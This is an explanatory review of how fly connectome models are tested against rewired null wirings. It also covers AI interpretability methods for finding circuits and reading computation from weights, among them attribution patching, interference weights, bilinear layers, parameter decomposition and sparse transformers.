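With transferred parameters, the mirrored network did worse than predicting no motion, because the decoder read its signals backwards. It also did worse than the shape shuffle in all 50 released models, the reverse of the ranking the known solution implies. The penalty was larger in models that had learned the task better, as expected if the penalty measures how closely the parameters fit the wiring they were trained on.

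Further training reduced the mirrored network's error but had not corrected the ranking after 20,000 updates. Liu attributes this to training moving quickly along some combinations of parameters and slowly along others. If each update removes 0.01% of the remaining distance along one such combination, 82% of the distance is left after 2,000 updates and 14% after 20,000, so a network that starts far from its own solution can perform poorly for a long time. Liu did not measure these rates in Flyvis, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. In one model trained for 100,000 updates, the ranking depended on whether Liu used the final version or the one with the lowest error, because the real network had become worse.

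A fair test would train each wiring from random values until it stops improving. Dhiman began from random values but stopped after ten steps, and Liu trained for much longer but began from the real network's solution. When Liu trained the real wiring from scratch for 250,000 updates, its error was 5.59, worse than most of the published models, so it would have been an unreliable baseline for comparison with altered wirings. Performing best in a fair test also would not prove that a model works like the fly, since Flyvis models whose T4c cells prefer opposite directions have nearly the same error.

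### How free parameters weaken the test

In the compass studies, the result also depends on how many parameters the modeller lets training adjust. In *From Synapses to Dynamics* (NeurIPS 2025), Duan, Dong and Fiete fitted the compass's unknown physiology for each cell type, without adjusting individual neurons or synapses. Starting from the raw connectivity, they obtained a network that holds a heading and updates it correctly as the simulated fly turns, even though the measured wiring is much less symmetrical than the ideal ring in textbook models. In the manuscript *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics* (2024), Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues showed mathematically that the compass connectomes of four different flies become exact rings if the weights of a few cell types are rescaled.

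These results show that the real wiring can produce a compass, given a few fitted numbers, but not that other wirings would fail. Yad and Nabila describe an earlier study by Yad that trained networks with the male fly's compass wiring and with rewired versions of it. The network with the real wiring held a heading with a median error of 1.7°. It beat 29 of 30 randomly rewired networks, but only 24 of 30 whose rewiring kept each neuron's number of connections. Ranking seventh or better among 31 networks would happen by chance 23% of the time, so the study did not establish an advantage over this second group.

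Liu's degree-preserving nulls, by contrast, never worked. The likely reason is that Liu varied only six parameters for the whole circuit, while trained networks can adjust a gain for each neuron, and the male circuit has 434 neurons. Adjusting that many gains can compensate for poor wiring. A claim about wiring is therefore stronger when the model has few adjustable parameters, provided they can reach the values found in the animal.

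The wiring still affected how the trained networks stored a heading. In a pilot experiment by Yad and Nabila, networks with the real wiring represented headings on a nearly round ring of activity, while those with thoroughly shuffled wiring used a distorted loop. Heading error alone would barely reflect this difference. But both kinds of network were equally sensitive to small changes in their weights.

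Yad and Nabila's main experiment shows the danger of transferring parameters most clearly. Networks trained on one fly's compass wiring did little better than guessing on another fly's. Multiplying all the transplanted networks' weights by the best single factor reduced the median error only from 87° to 83°. A transferred comparison would treat the second fly's compass as a failed null, as it did Liu's mirrored connectome, even though both flies' wirings came from real brains.

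### What the larval wiring adds to its statistics

Therianos (2026), in the June 2026 preprint *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, avoided tuning altogether. The study simulated the 2,825 neurons of the larval brain that can all reach one another through chains of connections. Every neuron followed the same rule, and Therianos fitted nothing to the real wiring, so the altered wirings could not inherit parameters that favoured it. Therianos also tested which properties of the activity depend on the exact wiring, rather than which wiring performs a task better.

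The main null model consisted of 1,000 rewired brains that kept each neuron's numbers of partners and its total output. Their overall behaviour closely matched that of the real network. One measure, which compares the strongest single-step amplification with the long-run amplification, was 1.325 for the real wiring, 1.309 on average for the rewired brains, and 2.079 for an unstructured random network. Once input was broad, the real and rewired networks could also sustain nearly the same number of independent activity patterns. A modeller who reproduced only these properties would therefore learn almost nothing about the specific circuit.

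Therianos sent random input through 80 entry points and counted the neurons whose activity passed a threshold. The input activated 20% of neurons in the real wiring and 67% in the rewired brains. In the real wiring, activity was concentrated in the smell pathway and mostly did not reach the mushroom body, while in the rewired brains it reached almost all of the mushroom body. Correig-Fraga and colleagues saw a similar contrast in the adult brain, where random long connections spread activity to nearly every neuron. Their networks with wider spread were more accurate on the visual tasks, so a narrower spread is not necessarily an advantage.

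A class-preserving null, which kept the number of connections between each pair of 18 cell classes, activated 39% of the neurons. The pattern of connections between classes therefore accounts for part of the confinement of activity, and the choice of partners within classes accounts for the rest. Kenyon cells depend most on this finer wiring. Only 6.5% of them were active with the measured wiring, compared with 95% in the class-preserving null.

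The main null model doesn't preserve each neuron's total input, which is the weakness shown in the swapping example. When Therianos restored each neuron's total input in a rewired brain, about 37% of the confinement returned, but the activity went to largely different neurons. The finding held across different assignments of excitation and inhibition and different input strengths. However, it comes from a simulation whose neurons all behave alike, and Therianos does not claim that a living larva's brain would show the same pattern.

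Therianos withdrew two other findings that did not hold up under stricter controls. One concerned the mushroom body's input zone, where a few odour neurons connect to many Kenyon cells and so spread odour signals over more independent patterns. In its best run, the real wiring expanded the signals by a factor of 1.535, more than any of 30 rewired networks, which reached at most 1.522. Averaged over three runs, however, the factor was 1.42 for the real wiring and 1.37 for the rewired networks, a difference well within the rewired networks' normal variation. The other finding was an unusual role for the lateral horn, a second centre for processing smell, but random groups with the same number of neurons looked just as unusual.

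*Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis* (2026), a September preprint on the adult male fly, found that cell types can account almost completely for how slowly a random walk along the connections between neurons loses its dependence on where it started. The rate of loss is set by a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean slow loss. For the real wiring this number is 0.945, so about a third of the initial bias remains after 20 steps. Shuffling targets across the whole network reduced it to about 0.15, which leaves about 2% after two steps. Shuffling targets only within each pair of cell types left it at 0.945.

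This result held when the analysis included every connection, but with a minimum of five synapses per connection, the type-preserving null reproduced the slow forgetting in only two of three attempts. For the larva's Kenyon cells, partner choice within the 18 classes mattered a great deal, but those classes are far broader than the adult's thousands of cell types. Results from Liu's mushroom body model suggest that cell types matter more than individual cells' partners, since shuffling Kenyon cells within a subtype made no clear difference to memory in 97% of the settings.

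## Circuit-finding methods from AI tested on the fly vision model

Comparing a connectome with rewired versions of it tests the wiring diagram as a whole, but it doesn't show which parts of a working model produce a particular behaviour. AI researchers face the same problem with language models, and they have developed methods that automatically find a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's parts that produces one behaviour. They usually claim only that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, not that it is the smallest possible, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Two 2026 preprints test such methods on simulated fly circuits, where researchers can check the answers directly.

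### Ablation and cheaper estimates of it

To ablate part of a network, a researcher disables it and measures how much the output changes for the same input. The result depends on how the researcher disables the part. Suppose an inhibitory connection always delivers a current of about −10, which rises or falls by 1 depending on the stimulus. Setting the current to zero removes this variation but also the steady inhibition, so the receiving cell may become far more active than it ever normally is.

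Replacing the current with its average keeps the steady −10 and removes only the changes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe this as deleting the information that varies across inputs and keeping what is constant. A third option, activation patching, copies the part's activity from a run on a different input. To find where a language model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can insert activity from a run on "The Louvre is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the part handles the landmark rather than, for example, English grammar.

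All three options need a separate run for every part, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching instead estimates every effect at once from the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each part's activity. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to the connections between parts, a version they call edge attribution patching:

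$$\text{estimated effect} = (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

Here $e_{\text{old}}$ is the signal a connection normally carries, $e_{\text{new}}$ is its replacement, and $L$ is the measure of the output. Two forward runs and one backward calculation give the estimates for all connections.

The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly. If a signal crosses the same kind of connection twice, as it can in a network with loops, the output is proportional to the square of the connection's strength. Suppose it equals the square. At a strength of 3, the output is 9 and the slope is 6, so the estimated effect of removing the connection is −18, twice the true effect of −9. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in language models comes from nonlinear steps between the part and the output, rather than from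 the part itself. Their correction uses the second derivative, which measures how the slope changes. In this example it adds ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 to the estimate, giving the correct −9. An older method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the path from 0 to 3 and also gives −9.

Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with direct patching on a small language model. The two agreed only weakly (an R² of 0.27), and the estimates from edge attribution patching were about twice as large as the true effects. Even so, on two of three tasks it recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than a slower method that patches connections directly. But the hand-found circuits may be wrong, so they are an unreliable standard for judging these methods.

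### An answer key for 604 connections

Flyvis can provide a better test of circuit-finding methods. Each of its 604 scale factors controls all the connections from one cell type to another, so a researcher can set each factor to zero in turn and measure the true effect of removing those connections within the model. The model's parts are also named after biological cell types, so a circuit found in Flyvis is a claim about cells that physiologists can find in a fly.

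Aashish Dhawan tested these methods in the October 2026 preprint *FlyHack*, using the ten released models with the lowest stored task error. The main behaviour was the decoder's estimate of motion when stripes drift across the eye. If removing a connection lowers the estimated speed in the true direction from 10 to 4, that connection's effect is 0.6.

Dhawan first replaced a connection's current with its average from the same film clip. But a connection's average current can differ between rightward and leftward stripes, so the replacement can leak the direction of motion into the network. Dhawan therefore took the averages from separate films with motion in three other directions.

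The table shows how well edge attribution patching predicted the true effects, averaged over the main behaviour and a second one. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put all 604 connections in the right order, and 0 means the estimated order is unrelated to the true one.

| Replacement assumed by the estimate | Replacement actually made | Rank correlation | Share of the true top 20 found in the estimated top 20 |
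|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.893 | 50% |
| Zero | Average from other films | 0.126 | 49% |
| Average from other films | Average from other films | 0.872 | 66% |
| Zero | Current from the other behaviour | 0.123 | 48% |
| Current from the other behaviour | Current from the other behaviour | 0.788 | 57% |

The method works well when the estimate and the experiment use the same replacement. When they differ, the estimated ranking of connections is nearly unrelated to the ranking the experiment gives. Suppose the current through connection P averages 10 and varies by 1, while the current through Q averages 0 and varies by 2. Removing P does more damage if the replacement is zero, but removing Q does more damage if the replacement is the average. An estimate that assumes zero will therefore rank P first, which is wrong if the experiment uses the average.

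Mismatched estimates still identified many of the important connections. They ranked a connection from the true top 20 above one from outside it about 93% of the time, compared with 97% for matched estimates. Their own top 20 included about 10 of the true top 20, while random guessing would include fewer than one. The mismatch mainly distorts the estimated effect sizes and the order of the many connections that matter little.

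For average replacement, the matched estimates from integrated gradients had correlations of only 0.565 and 0.385 with the true effects on the two behaviours, even though it is supposed to be the more careful method. One likely reason is that Dhawan's version scales all 604 connections down together, while the true effects are measured by changing one connection at a time.

The leak could also have led a reader to conclude wrongly that gradients overlook inhibition in the fly's circuit. With averages from the same clip, 56% and 63% of the important connections that the two attribution methods missed were inhibitory. With averages from other films, the figures fell to 44% and 50%, close to the 43–46% of all important connections that are inhibitory.

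### Why the top connections do not make a circuit

Dhawan tested whether a set of connections was sufficient to act as a circuit by switching off all the others and showing the model eight clips of moving stripes. A clip counted as reproduced if the model's estimate stayed within 45° of its original direction and between half and twice its original size, without runaway activity. Adding the most helpful connection at each step, for up to 60 steps, never reproduced six of the eight clips in any of the ten models. When connections were added in order of their true individual effects, reproducing six clips took a median of 320 of the 604 connections. In the order given by edge attribution patching, the median was all 604.

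The individual effects in the second test were correct, so bad estimates cannot explain the failure. Removing one connection measures its contribution while everything else still works. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a part C that responds if either A or B is active. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other still activates C. Both A and B score zero, so a circuit made of the top-scoring parts would include neither and would fail.

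Two weaker tests gave much smaller circuits, but these sizes were misleading. When the replacement values were averages from the same clip, the search found sets with a median of 4.5 connections in 16 of 20 cases, but only three of those sets contained any route from the photoreceptors to the decoder. The rest had no access to the image and relied on information leaked through the averages. The other test accepted any set that kept more than 80% of the output on one stimulus. Sets of two to eight connections passed, but they reproduced the output for at most two of the eight clips. Removing most of the network can increase its output, so a test with no upper limit can accept broken networks.

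Circuit tests on language models are similarly sensitive. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that each disabled parts of the model in a different way. They also found that seemingly minor changes in method could greatly alter a circuit's score.

### Circuits made of cell types

Biologists would more naturally describe a circuit as a list of cell types. Dhawan tested such lists by directly measuring the tuning of the four T4 and four T5 subtypes. The decoder was unsuitable because it reads 34 cell types, and silencing most of them disrupts it whatever the circuit computes. A subtype passed if it kept at least half its direction selectivity and its preferred direction stayed within 45° of that in the full model. A list passed if at least six of the eight subtypes did.

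The search started with 21 cell types (the photoreceptors, lamina cells, T4 and T5) and added up to 15 others, one at a time. It succeeded in 25 of the 50 models, after a median of seven additions. Mi1 appeared in all 25 successful sets, TmY15 in 23 and Mi4 in 17. The textbook motion pathway, a list of 32 types, passed in only 4 of the 50 models, but it did better than random lists of the same size, which scored zero in 989 of 1,000 draws.

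A circuit's apparent size depends on whether it is described in cell types or connections. In six of the first ten models, the search found a sufficient set of cell types after adding four to nine types. Those types brought in 71 to 164 connection classes, most of which Dhawan could remove without failing the test, leaving 13 to 31 on top of a common core of 184. A direct search over single connections failed in all ten models, but it could add at most 60, fewer than any of the cell-type sets had brought in. The counts of four cell types and 197 connection classes both depend on what the search could remove, so neither is the circuit's true size.

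The success rate is also somewhat inflated because the tuning test has no upper limit on how strongly a cell responds. When Dhawan required each subtype's difference between preferred and null responses to stay within a factor of two of its original value, only two of the six sets still passed.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar dependence in five language models. They analyzed circuits made of large components and circuits made of single neurons. The large components that mattered for a task recurred across examples, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on the task about as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but barely recurred from one example to the next. The circuits also depended on the attribution method. Two methods applied to the same task found component circuits that overlapped by only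 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the circuits one of those methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

### The same intervention in fifty models

Silencing T4 and T5 should be the simplest test, because flies lose their motion responses when researchers block these cells. Dhawan predicted that no Flyvis model would then reproduce more than two of the eight clips. That held in 40 of the 50 models, 18 of which reproduced none. Eight others reproduced three or four clips, and two reproduced six, enough to count as intact. The results are harder to interpret than those of the experiment in flies, because T4 and T5 supply 8 of the decoder's 34 inputs. A model may therefore fail because the decoder has lost signals it was trained to use, even if the rest of the circuit still computes motion.

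The circuits found in these models are also only as realistic as the models. Across the ensemble, 190 of the 400 preferred directions of T4 and T5 subtypes were within 45° of the fly's, against 100 expected by chance. T4 directions matched more often than T5 directions, 109 out of 200 against 81. A mistake in the angle convention cannot explain the low total, since rotating or mirroring the fly's map made the match worse. The tuning test compares each reduced model with its own full version, so a circuit can pass it perfectly while its T4c cells prefer the wrong direction.

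Dhawan found no association between a model's stored task error and either the success of the cell-type search or the effect of silencing T4 and T5. The stored error is a weak measure of task performance, because the released package doesn't record exactly how the original team calculated it or which clips each model trained on.

### Illusions without the fly's wiring

Dhawan also trained 15 convolutional networks on the same film task. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and its design isn't based on the fly. The smallest of the 15 had 8,161 parameters, as many as Flyvis and its decoder combined, and the largest had almost a million.

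One test used reverse-phi, an illusion in which a pattern seems to move backward if its contrast flips at every step. Simple dark and bright stripes are a poor stimulus for it because a correct motion detector would also report backward motion. If the stripes repeat every 30°, flipping them is the same as shifting them by 15°, so a 4° step to the right plus a flip is the same as 19° to the right, which looks identical to 11° to the left. Dhawan added grey stripes to break this exact equivalence, although the backward motion remained in the pattern.

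Between 14 and 46 of the 50 Flyvis models reversed direction on the 30° pattern, depending on its speed. The convolutional networks also reversed at some speeds, including all ten small and medium ones on a 90° pattern at 66° per second, so the illusion is not evidence for fly wiring.

Neither kind of network reproduced a second illusion. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeating brightness gradients, but turn much less when researchers silence T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 Flyvis models would indicate the fly's turning direction. For each orientation of the gradient, only three models did, and no model did for both. The typical response was under 3% of the response to moving stripes.

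Flyvis was harder to fool than the convolutional networks with small image changes chosen to reverse the motion estimate. At medium contrasts, the changes had to be about twice as large as for the smallest convolutional networks, but this advantage mostly disappeared against the larger ones. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the wiring, because the networks also differ in their loops, time constants, decoders and length of training. Dhawan lists other limits: most stimuli were repeating stripes, the attribution results come from ten models of a single design, and small numerical differences between runs could change the path of a search.

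### The smallest sufficient set of neurons

In *ApproxBrain*, a November preprint, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of neurons that can perform a task, for each of several levels of permitted loss. Their main test used the walking simulator of Pugliese and colleagues, a nerve-cord model with 4,604 neurons. They did not use Flyvis.

Every candidate set had to contain the stimulated DNg100 neuron and all 144 motor neurons, so that a search could not succeed by deleting the output it was supposed to preserve. These 145 neurons could not produce the walking rhythm alone. Adding the three interneurons that Pugliese and colleagues had identified made a set of 148, which passed in all 32 new random draws of the model's parameters. Its rhythm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.017 on average. Removing any one of the three interneurons made the set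 fail every time. The set also failed when the researchers replaced one of them with the matching cell from the other side of the body.

Whether this circuit is unique depends on the permitted loss. A fourth interneuron can replace one of the three with an average loss of 0.078, which is within a limit of 0.10 but not 0.05. Adding the fourth cell to the original 148 reduced the loss in the worst draw from 0.332 to 0.004, so an unnecessary cell may still make the circuit more reliable.

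Mahdavi and colleagues then changed only the task. The first task required a strong average rhythm among the active motor neurons, and the search kept 155 neurons. The second required at least half the usual share of motor neurons to oscillate, and the search kept 149. Besides the 145 compulsory neurons, the two solutions included 11 neurons in total, of which they shared three.

This evidence that the circuit depends on the task is weaker than it appears. The known 148-neuron set performs the first task, so the search missed a smaller solution when it kept 155. The comparison doesn't rule out that these 148 neurons would also pass the second test, in which case one circuit would serve both tasks. The search was also unreliable. In a separate experiment with a looser limit, it reached 148 neurons from five of seven starting points but stopped at 319 and 4,046 from the other two.

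The permitted loss had a much larger effect in a model of the male fly's whole central nervous system, which has 176,422 neurons. With a limit of 0.05, the search kept 113,578 neurons. With a limit of 0.5, it kept 18,845, just 93 more than the compulsory sensory and motor neurons. The compulsory neurons alone failed the 0.5 limit. Adding the 93 met it, but the reduced network still lost 46% of the match to the original response. In a smaller nerve-cord model, the compulsory neurons alone reproduced 95% of the response, so there was no hidden circuit to find. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that any claim about a small circuit should be accompanied by the result for the compulsory neurons alone.

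### Lessons for the methods and for the fly

The Flyvis results support using gradients to shortlist parts of the network. A researcher would then ablate those parts directly, test them together, and repeat the test in several trained models. Repeating the test is the easiest step to skip because researchers often have only one trained network. In Flyvis, a researcher who picked one of the two models that withstand the loss of T4 and T5 could conclude that motion vision doesn't need them.

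The evidence about the fly is much weaker. Mi1 appeared in every successful set of cell types, which agrees with the experiments in which blocking Mi1 stopped flies' T4 cells from responding. TmY15, which lies outside the textbook pathway, appeared almost as often, so it is a reasonable candidate for a similar experiment. The failure on stationary gradients shows that Flyvis lacks something that flies have. Dhawan suggests that training on optic flow may suppress the response but did not test this.

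The three walking interneurons are also candidates for silencing in flies. The search that recovered them used the same simulator and criterion as the original discovery, so it doesn't provide independent support. Guan and colleagues found that many randomly rewired nerve cords also produce a rhythm, which suggests the criterion is lenient.

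## Reading computation from the weights of artificial networks

Circuit-finding methods start with a chosen behaviour and a set of inputs, and their results depend on both. Weight-based interpretability tries to avoid that dependence by explaining what a network computes mainly from its learned weights. The weights are the same for every input, so an explanation based on them could cover inputs that nobody has tested. If only a very unusual image would cause a digit recognizer to make a particular mistake, the cause of that mistake is already in its weights.

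Most interpretability research studies activations, the values that a network's units take on sample inputs, rather than weights. A researcher might run a language model on thousands of documents, find the ones that activate a unit most strongly, and infer what the unit represents. This shows when a unit is active, but Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that it generally does not explain how the weights produce the unit's value.

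### Why one neuron is a poor unit

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. If each neuron represented one feature, each weight would describe a relation between two features, and a list of weights would be fairly easy to read. But many neurons respond to several unrelated features. Suppose one neuron responds to French text and football, and another in the next layer responds to computer code and legal documents. The weight between them could describe any of four relations, such as French making code more likely or football making legal documents more likely, and its value doesn't show which.

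Superposition is one explanation for such neurons. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several neurons. These patterns overlap, but they seldom interfere with one another because most features are absent from any one input.

### How a spurious weight appears

Suppose a network has to pass three features, French, football and code, through only two neurons. French sets neuron 1 to 1, and football sets neuron 2 to 1. Code sets neuron 1 to 0.6 and neuron 2 to 0.8, so it shares a neuron with each of the others. The next layer has one output unit per feature, and each unit's weights from the two neurons match its feature's weights to them. The effective weight from a feature to an output unit is the product of the weights along each route, summed over both routes. From football to the code unit, it is (0 × 0.6) + (1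 × 0.8) = 0.8.

| Feature in the text | French unit | Football unit | Code unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Football | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Code | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The weights of 1 perform the network's task. The weight of 0.8 between football and code exists only because both features use neuron 2. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such a connection an interference weight in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Someone reading the table might wrongly conclude that the network uses football as evidence of code.

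The network still works on most inputs if each output unit subtracts 0.8 from its input and sets negative results to zero. Football alone then gives 0.2 at the football unit and 0 at the code unit. But a French text about football gives the code unit an input of 1.4 and an output of 0.6, three times its output for actual code. If such texts are rare in the training data, the mistake adds little to the network's error, so training may not remove it.

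Olah and colleagues trained networks of this form to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. In two copies trained from different random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and real connections of many different strengths, some interference weights were as large as real ones, so discarding small weights could not remove the interference.

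A more reliable test is to ablate each weight and see whether the network's error rises. This takes a lot of computation because the number of possible weights grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features would have 100 trillion possible weights. Olah and colleagues call their results preliminary. They suspect that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, can mostly ignore interference weights, but they say this claim needs serious scrutiny. They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a network fail.

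### Multiplying weights along a path

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. In a transformer, the standard design, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention layers copy information between tokens, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which contain the neurons) process each token separately. Both kinds of layer read from the residual stream and add their results to it, so the final prediction is a sum of contributions from different paths. Multiplying the weight matrices along a path shows how its start directly affects its end.

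*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how to read computation from a transformer's weights. In a one-layer transformer without an MLP layer, the shortest path from input to output uses two matrices, one that turns the current token into a list of numbers and one that turns such a list into scores for the next token. Their product is a table of how much each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. A similar table describes how an earlier token affects the prediction through attention. Elhage and colleagues argued that researchers could get both tables from the weights without running the model. The attention table is incomplete, however, because the tokens in a text compete for a fixed total of attention, so how much an earlier token contributes depends on which other tokens are present.

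Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied path multiplication to a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread). The model has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The table linking each current token to each possible next token alone has 16.8 million entries, but it is the product of two matrices that together contain only about 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore cannot set every entry independently, and some entries are by-products of others.

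The MLP layer's neurons mix features, so the researchers replaced the layer with a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate it using many features, few of which are active at once. They then multiplied the weights along every path between tokens, positions, features and predictions, which produced about 331 million "virtual" weights.

One virtual weight was clearly interference. After the model reads ACETYLCHOLINE up to the token "IN", the direct path from "IN" gives its largest boost to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes a prediction worse whenever it affects one, though in practice other paths outweigh it.

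The researchers measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions, which they called its effectiveness. For a sample of weights, they also measured whether removing each one makes predictions better or worse on average. The weight to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size put "T" first and the correct "E" second. But size isn't always misleading, since the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text pointed to Chinese characters and punctuation, as expected.

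Most of the virtual weights do very little. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's error by about 0.01, from roughly 3.3 at the end of training. But the researchers estimated that keeping 90% of the total benefit from helpful weights would still take about 8 million virtual weights (2.4%), and keeping 99% would take about 45 million (13.6%). Even 8 million is nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. They suspect that a better choice of features would reduce the number of weights needed, but they have not found one.

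The method also needs a lot of data. Matrix multiplication gives the virtual weights without any text, but separating the useful ones from interference took about 537 million tokens to measure effectiveness and a billion for the sample. The transcoder's features also come from the model's activations on text.

### Layers that decompose exactly

MLP layers are hard to read from their weights partly because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input. Pearce and colleagues studied bilinear layers, in which each unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them. Suppose a unit has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

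$$(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$$

Each sum mixes the two inputs, so the weights alone are not very informative. The right-hand side shows that the unit compares the sizes of the inputs, regardless of their signs.

The same simplification works for any direction in the layer's output. The researchers choose an output of interest, such as the score for the digit 5, and collect all the pairwise products of inputs that affect it in a symmetric matrix $Q$. They then split $Q$ into its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

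$$\text{output} = x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue gives the strength and sign of that pattern's effect. The formula is exact for the whole layer, apart from any constant terms, which the method can also include. The researchers can obtain the formula without running the network.

In a one-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 were large. The most important patterns looked like parts of the digit, such as its horizontal top stroke. In another test, the researchers trained a network to label images by a hidden rule based on how similar each image was to one particular picture of a 1 or to its negative. A single eigenvector revealed the rule. Other researchers had worked out the same rule from a conventional network, but they needed the training images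 and a hint.

Language models are harder to analyze because a middle layer has no obvious outputs to choose. Pearce and colleagues took their output features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large collection. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found a small circuit that responds to a negation such as "not" when it comes with negative sentiment, and makes words such as "good" more likely. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the activity of the circuit's output feature.

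In models of up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors reproduced most features with a correlation above 0.75. That correlation counts only the inputs on which a feature is active, so it doesn't penalize approximations that respond when the feature is inactive. The exact formula applies to only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row multiply up to four inputs together, and eigenvectors don't separate the result as simply.

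The method hardly depends on data in shallow networks, but in deep ones it does, through the autoencoders. Its bigger limitation is that it needs bilinear layers, so it can't decompose the MLP layers of existing models that use other nonlinearities. Pearce and colleagues found that networks with bilinear layers perform almost as well as current designs.

### Splitting weights by the inputs that use them

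Parameter decomposition splits an ordinary network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, chosen so that only a few are needed for any one input. Many different sets of components have the same sum. For example, a weight of 0.8 could be 0.5 + 0.3 or 1 − 0.2. The method uses the network's behaviour on data to choose between them.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained components to meet three conditions. The components must sum to the network's weights, as few as possible must be needed to reproduce the output for each input, and each must be simple, roughly meaning that it reads and writes few directions in few layers. For each input, the software uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes. It then sums the top few and adjusts them until they produce the same output as the full network.

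The researchers tested this on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One, like the network in the football example, squeezes many features through a few neurons, and there the method found one component for each feature. It recovered the known mechanisms in all three networks with small errors.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) scales a later version of the method up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits each weight matrix into subcomponents that each read one direction and write one direction. Another network learns to predict which subcomponents are needed at each token. The method then switches off the others, fully or partly, in many combinations, including some selected by an algorithm to cause as much damage as possible.

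The combinations matter because two components can cancel each other's effects. If one adds 5 to a unit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result, so both count as needed under the stricter test.

The method used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. Many have recognizable roles, such as responding to opening brackets or to the first character of an emoticon. The decomposed model's error was 2.72 with all subcomponents switched on, compared with 2.71 for the original model. It rose to between 2.84 and 3.02 when the supposedly unneeded ones were switched off in various ways. The original model had reached those error levels after 27% and 8% of its training, respectively, so the decomposition loses a substantial part of what the model learned.

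The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows why the stricter test is important. The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". With only six subcomponents active, which carry information about "princess" and the verb, the probability rose to 0.895. But it fell below 0.0005 under an attack in which an algorithm chose which of the other subcomponents to switch back on, and how strongly. With a larger set of 150, the probability was 0.443 under the same kind of attack. The six subcomponents can produce the answer, but the model's computation involves many others, some of which suppress competing answers.

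The full decomposition is also vulnerable to such attacks. The researchers measured the damage by how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The damage was 0.83 when the attacking algorithm searched for the worst combination for 20 steps, and 40.2 when it searched for 320. They argue that requiring perfect resistance would be too strict, but they don't know how much is enough and would like more than they have.

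They also edited the model by hand, changing one subcomponent that responds to the start of an emoticon so that the model would complete it as a surprised face. This worked, but training a small adjustment on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. The manual edit still shows that the subcomponent does roughly what its description suggests.

Of the methods that work with a network's weights, this one may depend most on data. Text determines how the weights are split, which subcomponents count as needed, and what researchers call them. If the text never triggers a mechanism, the method will probably not isolate it.

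### Training with few connections

Another approach is to train the network so that its weights are easier to read. In the digit-recognizing networks described earlier, sparse connections left fewer ways to do the same task. Giving each neuron only a few connections also leaves training less room to spread a feature over many neurons, which is why Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, trained sparse transformers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

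The researchers trained the models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing the activity of everything else with its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code with similar accuracy.

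One circuit, with only nine connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

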